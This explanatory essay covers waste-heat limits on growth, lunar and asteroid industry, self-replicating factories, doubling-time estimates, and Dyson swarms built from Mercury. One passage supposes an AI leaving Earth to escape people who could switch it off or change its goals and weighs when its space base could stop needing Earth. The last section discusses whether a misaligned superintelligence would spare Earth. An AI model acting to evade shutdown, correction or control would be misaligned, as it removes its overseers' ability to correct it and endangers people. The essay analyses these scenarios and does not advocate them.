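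Solar power adds less heat than fission or fusion because the ground already absorbs much of the sunlight that falls on it. A panel warms the planet only to the extent that it is darker than what it covers. *Waste Heat and Habitability* points out that solar collectors can heat a planet this way, by making it less reflective, so Zhu and Zhu go slightly too far when they call solar power for computing thermodynamically safe.

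If desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight and a solar panel reflects 5%, the panel adds 30 watts of heat to the planet for every 100 watts of sunlight that hits it. At 20% efficiency it produces 20 watts of electricity, so each watt of electricity comes with 1.5 watts of extra heat. A typical nuclear plant releases about 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. Panels floating on the ocean, which is already dark, would add very little heat.

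How much industry Earth could support depends heavily on the energy source. Shulman suggests that an advanced economy might harvest 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, or about a million watts per person. The lower figure is 10,000 TW, nine doublings above current energy use. Reactors releasing that much heat would warm Earth by roughly 15 °C. Solar panels could supply the same power with far less warming, especially at sea, although they would shade a large area of ocean.

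Engineers could also offset the heat by reflecting more sunlight back into space. Reflecting 2% of the sunlight Earth now absorbs would cancel about 4.8 watts per square metre. An economy that had reached the 1 °C limit could then double a little more than twice before reaching it again.

### Energy and matter beyond Earth

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of it. Starting from 20 TW, energy use would have to double 13 times to match all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and about 44 times to match the Sun's whole output. Collecting sunlight in space would therefore allow up to about 31 more doublings than collecting it on Earth.

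Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times Earth's energy and capacity to shed heat. The capacity to shed heat matters as much as the energy, because collectors spread around the Sun can each radiate their own heat without warming anywhere people live. Even so, an economy that already used all of Earth's sunlight and doubled its energy use every year would need the Sun's entire output after 31 years. At Murphy's much slower pace, growing from today's energy use to the Sun's full output would take 1,300 years.

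A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and together capture much of its output. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a complete swarm would need 2.8 × 10²³ square metres of collectors. At one kilogram per square metre, it would weigh about 85% as much as Mercury, or more than 100 times as much as the asteroid belt. The belt alone could still supply collectors for almost 1% of the Sun's output, which is 37 doublings above humanity's current energy use. This optimistically assumes that builders could turn every kilogram of rock into collectors.

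The elements an industry needs are not all in the same place:

| Source | Plentiful | Scarce |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | Oxygen, silicon, iron, aluminium, calcium, magnesium, some titanium | Hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, chlorine, copper, zinc |
| Carbon-rich asteroids | Water locked in minerals, carbon, iron, magnesium, sulphur | Aluminium, copper |
| Metallic asteroids | Iron, nickel, cobalt, platinum and related metals | Water, nitrogen, aluminium, silicon |
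| Mercury | Magnesium, silicon, oxygen, sulphur, some carbon, iron in the core | Nitrogen, iron near the surface, water outside the polar craters |

The Moon is the obvious place to start because it is only three days away by rocket. Its soil is more than 40% oxygen by mass and contains the main ingredients of solar cells, metal beams and glass. But plastics, lubricants and many chemical processes need carbon and hydrogen, and ordinary lunar soil contains only about 100 parts per million of carbon and even less hydrogen. Some craters near the poles never get sunlight and hold some ice. In 2009 NASA crashed a spent rocket stage into one of them and estimated that the debris was about 5% water. This result is promising, but it comes from one measurement at one site.

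Carbon-rich asteroids could supply the carbon that the Moon lacks. The sample that a NASA probe brought back from the asteroid Bennu in 2023 was nearly 5% carbon. But it weighed only about 120 grams, and the round trip took seven years.

Mercury has more than four times the Moon's mass, and sunlight there is on average nearly seven times as strong as at Earth. But most of its iron lies under roughly 400 km of rock, and the planet is hard to reach because a spacecraft falling toward the Sun picks up speed that it then has to lose. NASA's MESSENGER probe took six and a half years to get into orbit around Mercury.

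Nobody has mined any of these places. Missions have brought back less than 400 kg of material from other worlds in total, nearly all of it Moon rock from the Apollo landings.

### What it costs to leave

A rocket has to carry its propellant with it, and it needs more propellant to lift that propellant. The rocket equation describes the result:

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the total change of speed the rocket must achieve, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with full tanks and m₁ is its mass with empty ones. Launches are demanding because, given the logarithm, each equal increase in Δv multiplies the required starting mass by the same factor.

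Reaching low Earth orbit takes about 9.4 km per second of velocity change, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3.5 km per second, the mass ratio m₀ / m₁ is e^(9.4/3.5), or nearly 15, so about 93% of the rocket's mass at launch must be propellant. The remaining 7% must include the tanks, engines and cargo, so the cargo is usually around 4% or less.

Escaping the gravity of a planet or moon also takes at least ½*v*² of kinetic energy per kilogram, where *v* is the escape speed. For Earth, where the escape speed is 11.2 km per second, this is about 63 megajoules per kilogram. For the Moon, where it is 2.4 km per second, the minimum is about 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, or 22 times less.

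These figures can mislead, because energy is a tiny part of what a launch costs. Sixty-three megajoules is 17.5 kilowatt-hours, or a few dollars' worth of electricity. Launching a kilogram on a Falcon 9 costs thousands of dollars, mostly for building, preparing and flying rockets. The Moon's weaker gravity saves money only if it makes the machinery needed to leave it much simpler.

Launching cargo from the Moon would probably be easier than launching it from Earth. A rocket with the same engines as one launched from Earth could escape the Moon with propellant making up half its mass, which leaves far more room for cargo. The Moon also has no air, so an electric catapult could throw cargo off the surface without any propellant. At an acceleration 100 times Earth's gravity, which metal ingots would survive, the track would have to be about 3 km long. Engineers have built small laboratory versions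 of such catapults, but none that could reach lunar escape speed.

Setting up industry on the Moon would first require launches from Earth. Going from low Earth orbit to the Moon's surface takes a further velocity change of about 6 km per second, so landing one kilogram of machinery requires at least 5.5 kg in low orbit, most of it propellant. A lunar factory built from parts shipped from Earth must therefore deliver at least 5.5 times its own mass to orbit before it has saved any launches. The true figure is higher, since this ignores the lander's tanks and engines, spare parts, and the propellant needed to slow the cargo down near Earth.

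A factory that runs for many years could plausibly manage that with heavy, simple goods such as radiation shielding, structural beams, radiators and liquid oxygen for rockets. Computer chips are a poor candidate because they weigh little and are extremely hard to make. If the factory could expand using local material, it would need fewer imports for each tonne it delivered, and lunar material would keep getting cheaper. Cheaper launches from Earth would make the factory cheaper to set up but also lower the prices it had to beat.

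Launches also release heat on Earth, so Zhu and Zhu argue that an orbital data centre must run long enough to keep at least as much heat off Earth as its launch released. This condition does not look hard to meet. If cargo makes up 4% of a methane-fuelled rocket, each kilogram in orbit requires burning about 23 kg of propellant, which releases roughly 250 megajoules. A satellite that weighs 40 kg for each kilowatt of computing keeps 25 watts of heat off Earth per kilogram, so it offsets the launch heat in about four months, as long as the same computing on Earth would have run on nuclear or fossil power.

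### Why Earth could come first

Earth already has factories, roads, power grids and people who can repair things. Its ores are unusually rich because hot water moving through rock has concentrated many metals over millions of years. The ore in a typical copper mine contains about 100 times as much copper as average rock in Earth's crust. The Moon has been too dry for most of this concentration to occur. Earth's air and water also provide cheap cooling.

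In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a self-replicating robot economy to grow on Earth first and expand into space later. They think energy would limit the number of robots before raw materials did, since past economies have escaped shortages by finding substitutes and mining poorer ores. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 10¹⁴ humanoid robots if each used as much power as a human body. That is more than 10,000 robots per person, while the world has so far built fewer than 100,000 in total. They think energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, or between 10 and 13 doublings, before industry has to leave Earth.

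Forethought, the research organisation where both authors work, gives a similar figure. Its *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold, and that solar power in space could raise it another billionfold. A 3,000-fold increase from 20 TW is 60,000 TW, or about a third of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere. Capturing that much would require covering most of the planet, including the oceans, with highly efficient panels. The figure is best read as a physical upper limit, and people would presumably object long before an economy came near it.

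Growth might also slow by itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that models of explosive growth depend heavily on a number, α, that measures how strongly output responds to more machines. If α is exactly 1, doubling the machines doubles output and growth can continue at the same rate, but if α is even slightly lower, output less than doubles and growth slows. If α is 0.9 and the economy always reinvests the same share of its output, the stock of machines would grow about 30% more slowly after five doublings and half as fast after ten, ignoring machines that wear out. This could delay the waste heat limit by years without preventing the economy from reaching it, but a lower α or faster wear could stop growth well short of the limit.

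The case for a push off Earth therefore depends on a long run of fast growth that nobody has observed. Shulman thinks such a transition will more likely than not begin within 20 years. The forum user who reposted the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) was more cautious, writing that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

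If growth does continue, some industries could leave Earth before others. Computing doesn't have to be near people the way homes and farms do. Shulman suggests that industries move to space if they use a lot of energy and produce only information. A computer in orbit could design a drug and send the formula to Earth at almost no cost, while the computer's heat stayed off Earth.

### Reasons to go before Earth is full

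Regulation could make space attractive to industry much earlier than heat would. Governments might restrict new power plants, limit AI hardware or refuse to let solar farms cover the oceans. Shulman doubts that rules in a few countries would hold back growth for long, because other places could earn enormous profits by inviting the industry in, as Dubai has done on a smaller scale. Companies would then move to those places before they moved to the Moon. Changing countries would not solve the heat problem, because 680 TW of heat would warm the whole planet wherever the reactors stood. Shulman suggests that states might receive heat quotas, like those for carbon emissions. Industries could not escape a worldwide quota by moving elsewhere on Earth, so strict cooperation among governments could give them the strongest reason to leave.

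Fear of rivals could also push industry into space. Shulman considers a country that deploys self-replicating machines in space a year before anyone else can. If the machines double every month, their number grows 4,096-fold in that year, and they may already occupy the Moon and the asteroids. Rivals who later acquired the same technology would find the best sites taken. A government or an AI that feared this might expand into space early even if production cost more there than on Earth. The argument depends on very fast doubling, because if the machines doubled only once a year, a year's head start would give the country only twice as many as it started with.

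An AI might also want to get away from people who could switch it off, change its goals or seize its hardware. The waste heat limit and the price of lunar oxygen would then hardly matter. The AI would judge a base in space by how soon the base could survive without deliveries from Earth. Leaving too early would be risky, because a small base with imported chips and no spare parts would depend on Earth even more than a data centre in Virginia does.

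## How an industry in space could stop needing Earth

A base in space stops depending on Earth once it can make and repair everything it uses. A self-replicating industry is a set of machines that together can make more of every machine in the set, even if no single machine can copy itself. An industry's closure is the share of its own parts, by mass, that it can make without imports. At 95% closure, it imports 5 kg of every 100 kg of new machinery.

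Earth's economy has full closure, meaning it imports nothing, but it needs billions of people to run it. Nobody has built a closed industry that runs without workers, even on a small scale. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, printed a set of its own plastic parts in 2008, but people supplied the motors, electronics and metal rods and assembled the copy.

### Factories that copy themselves

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-replication in the late 1940s. His imaginary machine has a constructor that can build anything from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, a controller that runs both, and a description of these three parts. The constructor reads the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can now do the same.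 Because the machine uses the description both as instructions and as something to copy, the description does not have to describe itself. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways.

Von Neumann let his machine pick finished parts out of a stockroom. Machines on the Moon would have to make the parts from rock, which is much harder. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports a ten-week NASA study of this problem from the summer of 1980. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a remark from the period that the idea already had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters".

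The NASA team imagined landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon, including 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots and 4 tonnes of robots for assembly and repair. The study's chapter on the factory, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), describes a remotely controlled plant that people could reprogram to make many products, including copies of itself that could also replicate. The team aimed for the factory to copy itself in about a year. They did not try to make it fully self-sufficient, and expected to import light parts that are hard to make, such as microchips and precision bearings.

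The team also found a tradeoff between closure and speed. American industry commonly uses 84 elements, and a lunar factory could in principle extract all of them. But some are so rare in lunar soil that the factory would have to process enormous amounts of it, and would need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. A fast-growing factory therefore needs designs that do without most of the rare elements. To prove that the factory could make all its own parts, engineers would also have to list every screw, spring and washer and show which machine makes each one. The team argued that this kind of closure was plausible but did not compile such a list.

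The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a smaller and faster design from a workshop the same year. The installation would weigh 37 tons and include an electric catapult, a machine shop and a six-ton chemical plant. The plant would process 40 times its own mass each year, or 60 tons in three months, which the workshop thought was enough to copy the catapult, the plant and the machine shop in 90 days. But only 23 of those 60 tons are aluminium, iron and silicon, and most of the rest is oxygen. This leaves too little solid material to copy all 37 tons, so 90 days is not a doubling time for the whole installation.

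### What the last few per cent cost

A lunar industry with 95% closure that grows to one million tonnes would have to import about 5% of that mass, or 50,000 tonnes. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, estimate that landing 1 kg near the lunar poles takes about 4 kg in low Earth orbit (less efficient engines could need 5.5 kg or more). The imports would therefore require about 200,000 tonnes in orbit, or 2,000 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. Half of the imports would go into the last doubling, and doubling the industry again would require about another 50,000 tonnes.

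If imports from Earth cannot grow as fast as the industry, the industry stops growing exponentially. With imports fixed at *I* per year and closure at *C*, it can add at most *I* / (1 − *C*) each year. With 1,000 tonnes of imports a year and 95% closure, it can add at most 20,000 tonnes a year, however many robots it has. At 99% closure, the same imports allow it to add up to 100,000 tonnes a year.

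Imports continue even after growth ends, because parts wear out. If the imported parts last five years, the million-tonne industry needs 10,000 tonnes of replacements every year to stay the same size. While the industry is still growing, even a stockpile of spare parts equal to ten times everything it has imported so far would run out before the industry had doubled in size four times.

Closure is measured by mass, so it can also make an industry look more independent than it is. A factory that imports 0.1% of its mass has 99.9% closure, but if that 0.1% is the chips that control its robots, the factory cannot make new working robots without deliveries from Earth. Even a small import could give Earth bargaining power, because Earth could cut it off as easily as a large one.

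### Starting with eight tonnes

Three decades after the NASA study, Metzger and colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed landing a small set of machines that could not copy itself, rather than a complete factory. The set would build up to full closure over several generations.

The first landing would weigh 7.7 tonnes. It would carry five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. Together they would use about 64 kilowatts and make 4 kg of parts an hour. Electronics account for about 390 kg, so a set that could make everything except its electronics would have about 95% closure by mass.

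Metzger and colleagues expected the first machines made on the Moon to be worse than the ones from Earth. Early refineries would produce "mongrel alloys" from mixed metals, so parts would need to be 2.5 times as heavy to be strong enough. They compared the second generation to machines of the 1700s. Later generations would gradually return to modern technology, while people on Earth supplied designs and missing parts.

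People would operate the first robots remotely. Signals take about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so an operator would work in a simulation of the site, and the robot would copy the operator's movements as closely as it could. Metzger and colleagues expected remote operation to become expensive as the number of robots grew, and it would not work in the asteroid belt, where a reply can take most of an hour. The robots would have to become almost fully autonomous by the sixth generation.

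Electronics follow a similar path. The second generation imports finished electronics boxes. The third makes circuit boards and simple components but imports the chips. The planned local share of electronics is 90% in the third generation, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth, when chip production starts, and 100% in the sixth.

If each generation takes two years and the machines work at full speed, the industry grows to about 40,000 tonnes and as many as 100,000 humanoid robots, after 41 tonnes of deliveries from Earth. It doubles about 12 times in roughly 12 years. A slower version needs only 12 tonnes of deliveries over about 20 years but ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. The slower industry stays near 100 tonnes for most of that time, because if it grew before it could make its own electronics, it would have to import more of them.

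Metzger and colleagues call their assessment "very rough", and its results depend on some optimistic inputs. Their main case assumes that each printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour, while commercial printers at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At those speeds, a generation could take up to 10 years. If the robots worked at a third of the planned speed, deliveries would double to about 83 tonnes, unless the project took longer. If the site had sunlight 40% of the time instead of 70%, the industry would be less than a tenth as large. The plan also relies on ice near the lunar poles for carbon and nitrogen, and excludes the cost of developing the machines and paying their operators.

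An industry in space would more plausibly become independent of Earth with people on site. In *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), Metzger called it highly desirable to start the industry beside a crewed lunar outpost. He estimated that the outpost and the development of the machines would together cost less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station. Governments that wanted to do this could afford it, but it would take far more human involvement than landing a seed of machines and leaving it to grow on its own.

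### Why chips would probably come last

Chips are light and valuable, so an industry in space would have little reason to stop importing them early. An AI chip on its circuit board weighs a kilogram or two and sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Even if shipping to the Moon cost $10,000 a kilogram, sending the chip there would usually cost less than buying it.

Making chips also takes an unusual amount of equipment. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, each weigh more than 150 tonnes and contain over 100,000 parts from hundreds of specialised suppliers. A single one outweighs the whole NASA seed. A chip factory also needs many other machines and extremely pure water, gases and chemicals. The standard way to purify silicon uses chlorine, which is scarce on the Moon, although a factory could recycle most of it.

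Metzger and colleagues answer that lunar chips need not match the best ones on Earth. Older kinds of chip are much easier to make and good enough to control a digger or a furnace. But an AI running the whole industry needs far more computing. With older chips, it would need more hardware and power to do the same work, and larger radiators to shed the heat. The industry could therefore reach a point where it can make everything it needs except suitable computers for the AI that manages it. The AI might still use the older chips if independence were worth the extra equipment and power.

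Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, has proposed avoiding chips by building computers from vacuum tubes, which need much simpler materials. Such computers might run simple machines, but they could not run anything like a modern AI model. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), he considered what traces an alien self-replicating probe would leave behind. He concluded that the Moon would be an ideal manufacturing base and that machines could use local material to build nuclear reactors there, modelled on Britain's early Magnox power stations. These reactors would supply power through the two-week lunar night.

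Ellery calls self-replication a "near-term capability for humanity". His evidence concerns individual pieces, such as the resources and the type of reactor, and doesn't establish when a complete factory could be built. It is more encouraging for energy and metals than for computing. He also thinks large language models are badly suited to physical work, and prefers AI that combines neural networks with explicit symbols.

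### How fast an industry could double

If an industry always takes the same time *T* to double, the time it needs to grow from a mass *M*₀ to a mass *M* is

t = T log₂(M / M₀)

Growing from 10⁹ kg (a million tonnes) to 10²³ kg (a little under a third of Mercury's mass) takes about 46 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to grow from 10⁹ kg to 10²³ kg |
|---|---|
| 1 month | about 4 years |
| 6 months | 23 years |
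| 1 year | 46 years |
| 2 years | 93 years |

The size of the seed matters much less than the doubling time. A seed 1,000 times as heavy saves only ten doublings. An industry that starts with the 7.7 tonnes that Metzger and colleagues would land needs 17 doublings to reach a million tonnes.

The formula assumes closure stays high and nothing runs out. It does not give a value for *T*, and published estimates range from days to years.

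Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* makes two rough estimates for Earth. The first compares the value American manufacturing added in 2022, about $2.6 trillion, with the $5.4 trillion of physical capital it used (the note prints "billion" for both figures, but the ratio is the same). If all of that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar thought better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less.

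They also estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and is twice as productive per hour, might do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would repay its cost in five months. But that price assumes existing factories, and building new ones quickly is expensive. After allowing for this, and then for cheap AI labour, they come back to about a year. Elsewhere in the same note they give "a few years", so the estimate is loose.

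Davidson and Hadshar expect a robot industry to grow faster as robots get cheaper to make, until it doubles in days or weeks. Their evidence for this final speed is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly, but a fruit fly eats food that other organisms have made, while a robot industry has to smelt its own metal. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that some other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and slow the whole industry's growth.

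### Following the supply chains

A figure for manufacturing alone leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, included them by using input-output tables, which are government statistics on how much each sector of the economy buys from every other sector. His *The AI industrial explosion part 1* divides the American economy into 398 sectors and calculates how fast the whole set could reproduce itself.

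In simplified form, the calculation balances what the economy makes against what it uses:

x = Ax + (δ + g)Kx

Here *x* lists how much each sector produces in a year. For each unit of output, *A* gives the materials and services a sector uses up, and *K* gives the equipment it needs. δ is the share of equipment that wears out each year, and *g* is the growth rate. Any output left after running the sectors and replacing worn equipment goes into new equipment. The highest *g* that satisfies the equation is called the Von Neumann growth rate.

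Suppose that in a hypothetical economy with one sector, each dollar of annual output uses up 50 cents of inputs and requires 60 cents of equipment, 5% of which wears out each year. If the remaining 50 cents all goes to replacing and adding equipment, the growth rate *g* satisfies 0.5 = (0.05 + *g*) × 0.6. So *g* is about 0.78 per year, and the economy doubles in roughly 11 months.

Binder gets a similar result from real tables. With robots and computers in place of workers, and factories running as hard as in a national emergency, he finds a growth rate of 0.788 per year. If owners consumed part of the output, the economy would take around two years to double. He also finds that worse ores, which make metals harder to mine, would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of what is left.

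These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine factories, and Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double while that mix changed. A purpose-built industry in space could have the right mix from the start, but it would have to build up from very little.

*The AI industrial explosion part 3* assumes that AI chooses better production methods but doesn't invent new ones. The AI could skip offices and driver's cabs, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and revive methods from as far back as 1947 that used more labour and less machinery. Under these assumptions, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

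Delays matter more as growth gets faster. If equipment could reproduce itself at a rate *k* but each new machine takes a time *L* to start working, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

g = k e^(−gL)

At *k* = 2 per year, an industry with no delay doubles in about four months. A six-month delay raises the doubling time to about seven months, and a two-year delay raises it to about 14. Shipments between the asteroid belt and the Moon could easily take years, so an industry spread across the solar system would grow more slowly than the same machines in one place. It would grow faster by copying complete factories at each site than by shipping parts between sites.

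*The AI industrial explosion part 4* looks for a limit that future technology could not beat. To reproduce itself, a power system must first produce as much energy as it took to build. A present-day solar farm takes about a year to do this. Binder describes a much lighter one, designed to last only one year, that could do it in about ten days. After adding the energy needed for factories, construction delays and transport, he finds that solar power could not double faster than once every ten days to a month. This limit applies only to the energy sector. Chips, robots and vehicles have much longer supply chains, which he thinks could slow growth more.

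All these calculations are for Earth. Solar collectors in space get more sunlight and need no batteries if they are never in shadow. But a lunar factory would have no rich ores, no air or rivers for cooling and no free oxygen. Binder's design stores energy in iron–air batteries, which take oxygen from the air. It also uses a lot of aluminium, which smelters on Earth usually produce by consuming blocks of carbon, and carbon is scarce on the Moon. His rates are therefore a reasonable guess for a mature industry in space, but an early one on the Moon would probably be slower.

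### Objections to fast doubling

Several readers doubted that chip production could keep up. One reader of Part 1 thought it might well be the main bottleneck, given the long lead times and the complexity of the machines. Binder replied that chip factories are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, so the economy could spend more on them to make up for the delays. He admitted that his tables might hide the problem inside a larger sector. The reader's point is stronger in space, where industry has to build a first chip factory before it can add more, and where chip factories can be essential even if they are a small share of the capital.

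Another reader asked who would buy all the products, arguing that as long as humans stay in control, growth should depend on how fast their demand grows. This is a serious objection to forecasts of economic growth on Earth, though governments in an arms race might want a great deal. It doesn't apply to an AI that builds factories for its own purposes.

A comment on *The Industrial Explosion* argued that factories powered by solar panels cannot double faster than the panels generate the energy used to make them. That is correct, and it rules out doubling in days or weeks with today's panels. Binder effectively answers this objection in the fourth part with lighter panels, but nobody has yet made these at scale.

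*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues more broadly that AI cannot set off explosive growth because energy use, waste heat and demand for materials would rise too quickly. More efficient machines would not help, on this view, because people would use more of them. The argument has some force on Earth after several more doublings, but once industry can leave, it is a better argument for expanding into space than for the claim that growth must stop.

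The forecasts also have no record of success yet. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 signs of an economic transformation caused by AI, and found no decisive evidence of one as of July 2026. This is weak evidence about what fully automated factories could do, because they do not exist yet, but it means the short doubling times come entirely from models.

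### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the best-known schedule for large-scale growth in space in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They wanted to know how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies and, if it is easy, why no aliens have arrived. The launches would need a large source of energy, so they worked out how to build a Dyson swarm using material from the planet Mercury.

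"Eternity in Six Hours" uses exploratory engineering, which means looking for designs that known physics allows even if nobody can build them yet. It assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and to automate any task that people can do. The paper proposes using material from Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a large group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The swarm would consist mostly of thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to 3.92 kg per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

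The schedule rests on five assumptions:

- The collectors turn a third of the sunlight that reaches them into useful power on Mercury.
- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet.
- A tenth of the power goes into launching material, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost.
- It takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in the right orbit.
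- Half of the material is suitable for collectors.

The collectors power the launch of material for more collectors, so the collector area can grow very quickly. One square kilometre of collectors at Mercury supplies about 3 gigawatts, of which 0.3 gigawatts goes into launching. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the launcher can lift 33 kg per second, or more than 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material makes nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors.

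Each five-year cycle therefore multiplies the collecting area almost 700 times, so about six cycles are enough to reach the 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres that the complete swarm needs. The schedule can be this short, even with five years of construction per cycle, because a working collector gathers the energy to launch the material for its own replacement in less than three days. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

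The plan probably provides enough energy for refining. Nine-tenths of the power leaves about 80 megajoules per kilogram for processing and losses, while by Binder's figures most common materials need at least a few megajoules to a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. Even if making collectors took ten times the planned energy, each cycle would still multiply their area nearly 70 times, and the swarm would take about 45 years to build. Getting the iron is harder, because most of it is in Mercury's core. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that the first collectors might have to use less iron.

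A bigger gap is that they include no separate mass or building time for the machines that dig, refine and launch the material. They start with a mine that already launches a million tonnes a year off the planet. For the amount of material handled to grow nearly 700-fold every five years, the machinery would have to double about every six months, which is in the middle of Binder's range for existing technology on Earth. If it doubled once a year instead, the project would take at least 55 years. In the last four years, the machines would have to lift an average of about two trillion tonnes every second, roughly as much as humanity now takes out of the ground in 20 years.

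Heat is worse. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that sending most of the Sun's output to Mercury would make the surface far too hot for any launch equipment. If all of it became heat there, the surface would reach about 97,000 K, while the most heat-resistant known solids melt at around 4,000 K. The essay assumes that the machines release one joule of heat on the planet for every joule they spend on lifting. The fastest possible schedule then depends on how hot the surface can get:

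| Surface temperature | Minimum time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|
| 1,000 K | about 13,600 years |
| 2,000 K | about 850 years |
| 3,000 K | about 170 years |
| 4,000 K | about 50 years |

Rock melts well below 2,000 K, so the 31-year schedule for the whole planet looks unrealistic unless the heat goes somewhere else. The essay considers several ways to move it, including huge radiators on rings around the planet and orbiting metal scoops to catch material thrown up from the ground. Its more practical suggestion is to use less of Mercury. If the collectors weighed a hundredth as much, builders would need to lift only about 1% of the planet, and at 2,000 K the heat limit would allow this in about 14 years. Builders could also mine asteroids, which have far more surface for their mass, so they lose heat more easily.

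The objection hardly affects the early part of the schedule, because the heat becomes a problem only after about two decades. By then the swarm would produce many times the power humanity uses today. Thirty-one years is best read as an optimistic estimate for a very large partial swarm.

### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg then propose using the finished swarm as a launch system. Each probe carries a replicator, a small machine that can land on an asteroid and build everything else from local material. Electromagnetic launchers accelerate the probes, so the probes need fuel only to slow down on arrival.

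| How the probe slows down | Speed | Mass of probe | Galaxies in reach | Time to power every launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

The times are based on a swarm that captures a third of the Sun's output, half of which goes into moving the probes. They include two probes for each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest speed, where a speck of dust could destroy a probe. Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them relative to very distant galaxies, which works only for some targets and takes much longer.

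The six hours in the title depend mostly on the replicator weighing only 30 grams, including its AI. Armstrong and Sandberg based that weight partly on acorns, which can weigh as little as a gram and still build a tree. But an acorn grows in soil, with air and water, and doesn't have to refine metal or make a computer. With a replicator of 500 tonnes, which they treat as an upper limit, the same launches would take between 754 and 11,400 years of the swarm's full output. Even the 500-tonne figure assumes a machine with complete closure that can make its own computers, and nobody has shown how to build one of any size.

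## Whether an expanding AI would spare Earth

Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light and holds about 0.2% of the planets' mass. Many people conclude that even a misaligned AI would have no use for the planet. Such an AI could mine the asteroids, build solar collectors around the Sun and leave people alone.

The argument that an expanding AI would spare Earth depends on several assumptions. The AI would have to prefer space to Earth, though it might be able to use both. Earth would need to have nothing worth taking, and the AI would have to move its industry into space before that industry ruined the planet. Even if the AI would give up very little by sparing Earth, it would still need some reason to do so.

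### The billionaire's $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Earth receives 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is $77.18. Arnault would never miss $77, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks. Likewise, an AI collecting all the Sun's energy would lose a little energy by leaving a gap for Earth, so it would leave one only if it wanted something on Earth to have the light.

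Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, similarly argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI does not have to choose between the energy in the Sun and the energy in living things, because it can harvest both. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares people with chimpanzees. Humans have plenty of land and mostly wish chimpanzees no harm, but they still clear the forests where chimpanzees live because they can use that land too.

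Readers objected that Arnault does give to charity, and that people on Earth would only be asking to keep what they already have. A billionaire who took over someone's tiny company might well agree to keep paying the founder $77 a year. But these objections assume that Arnault is a fairly normal human being. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the comparison narrowly. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, and whether he wants it matters far more than how rich he is.

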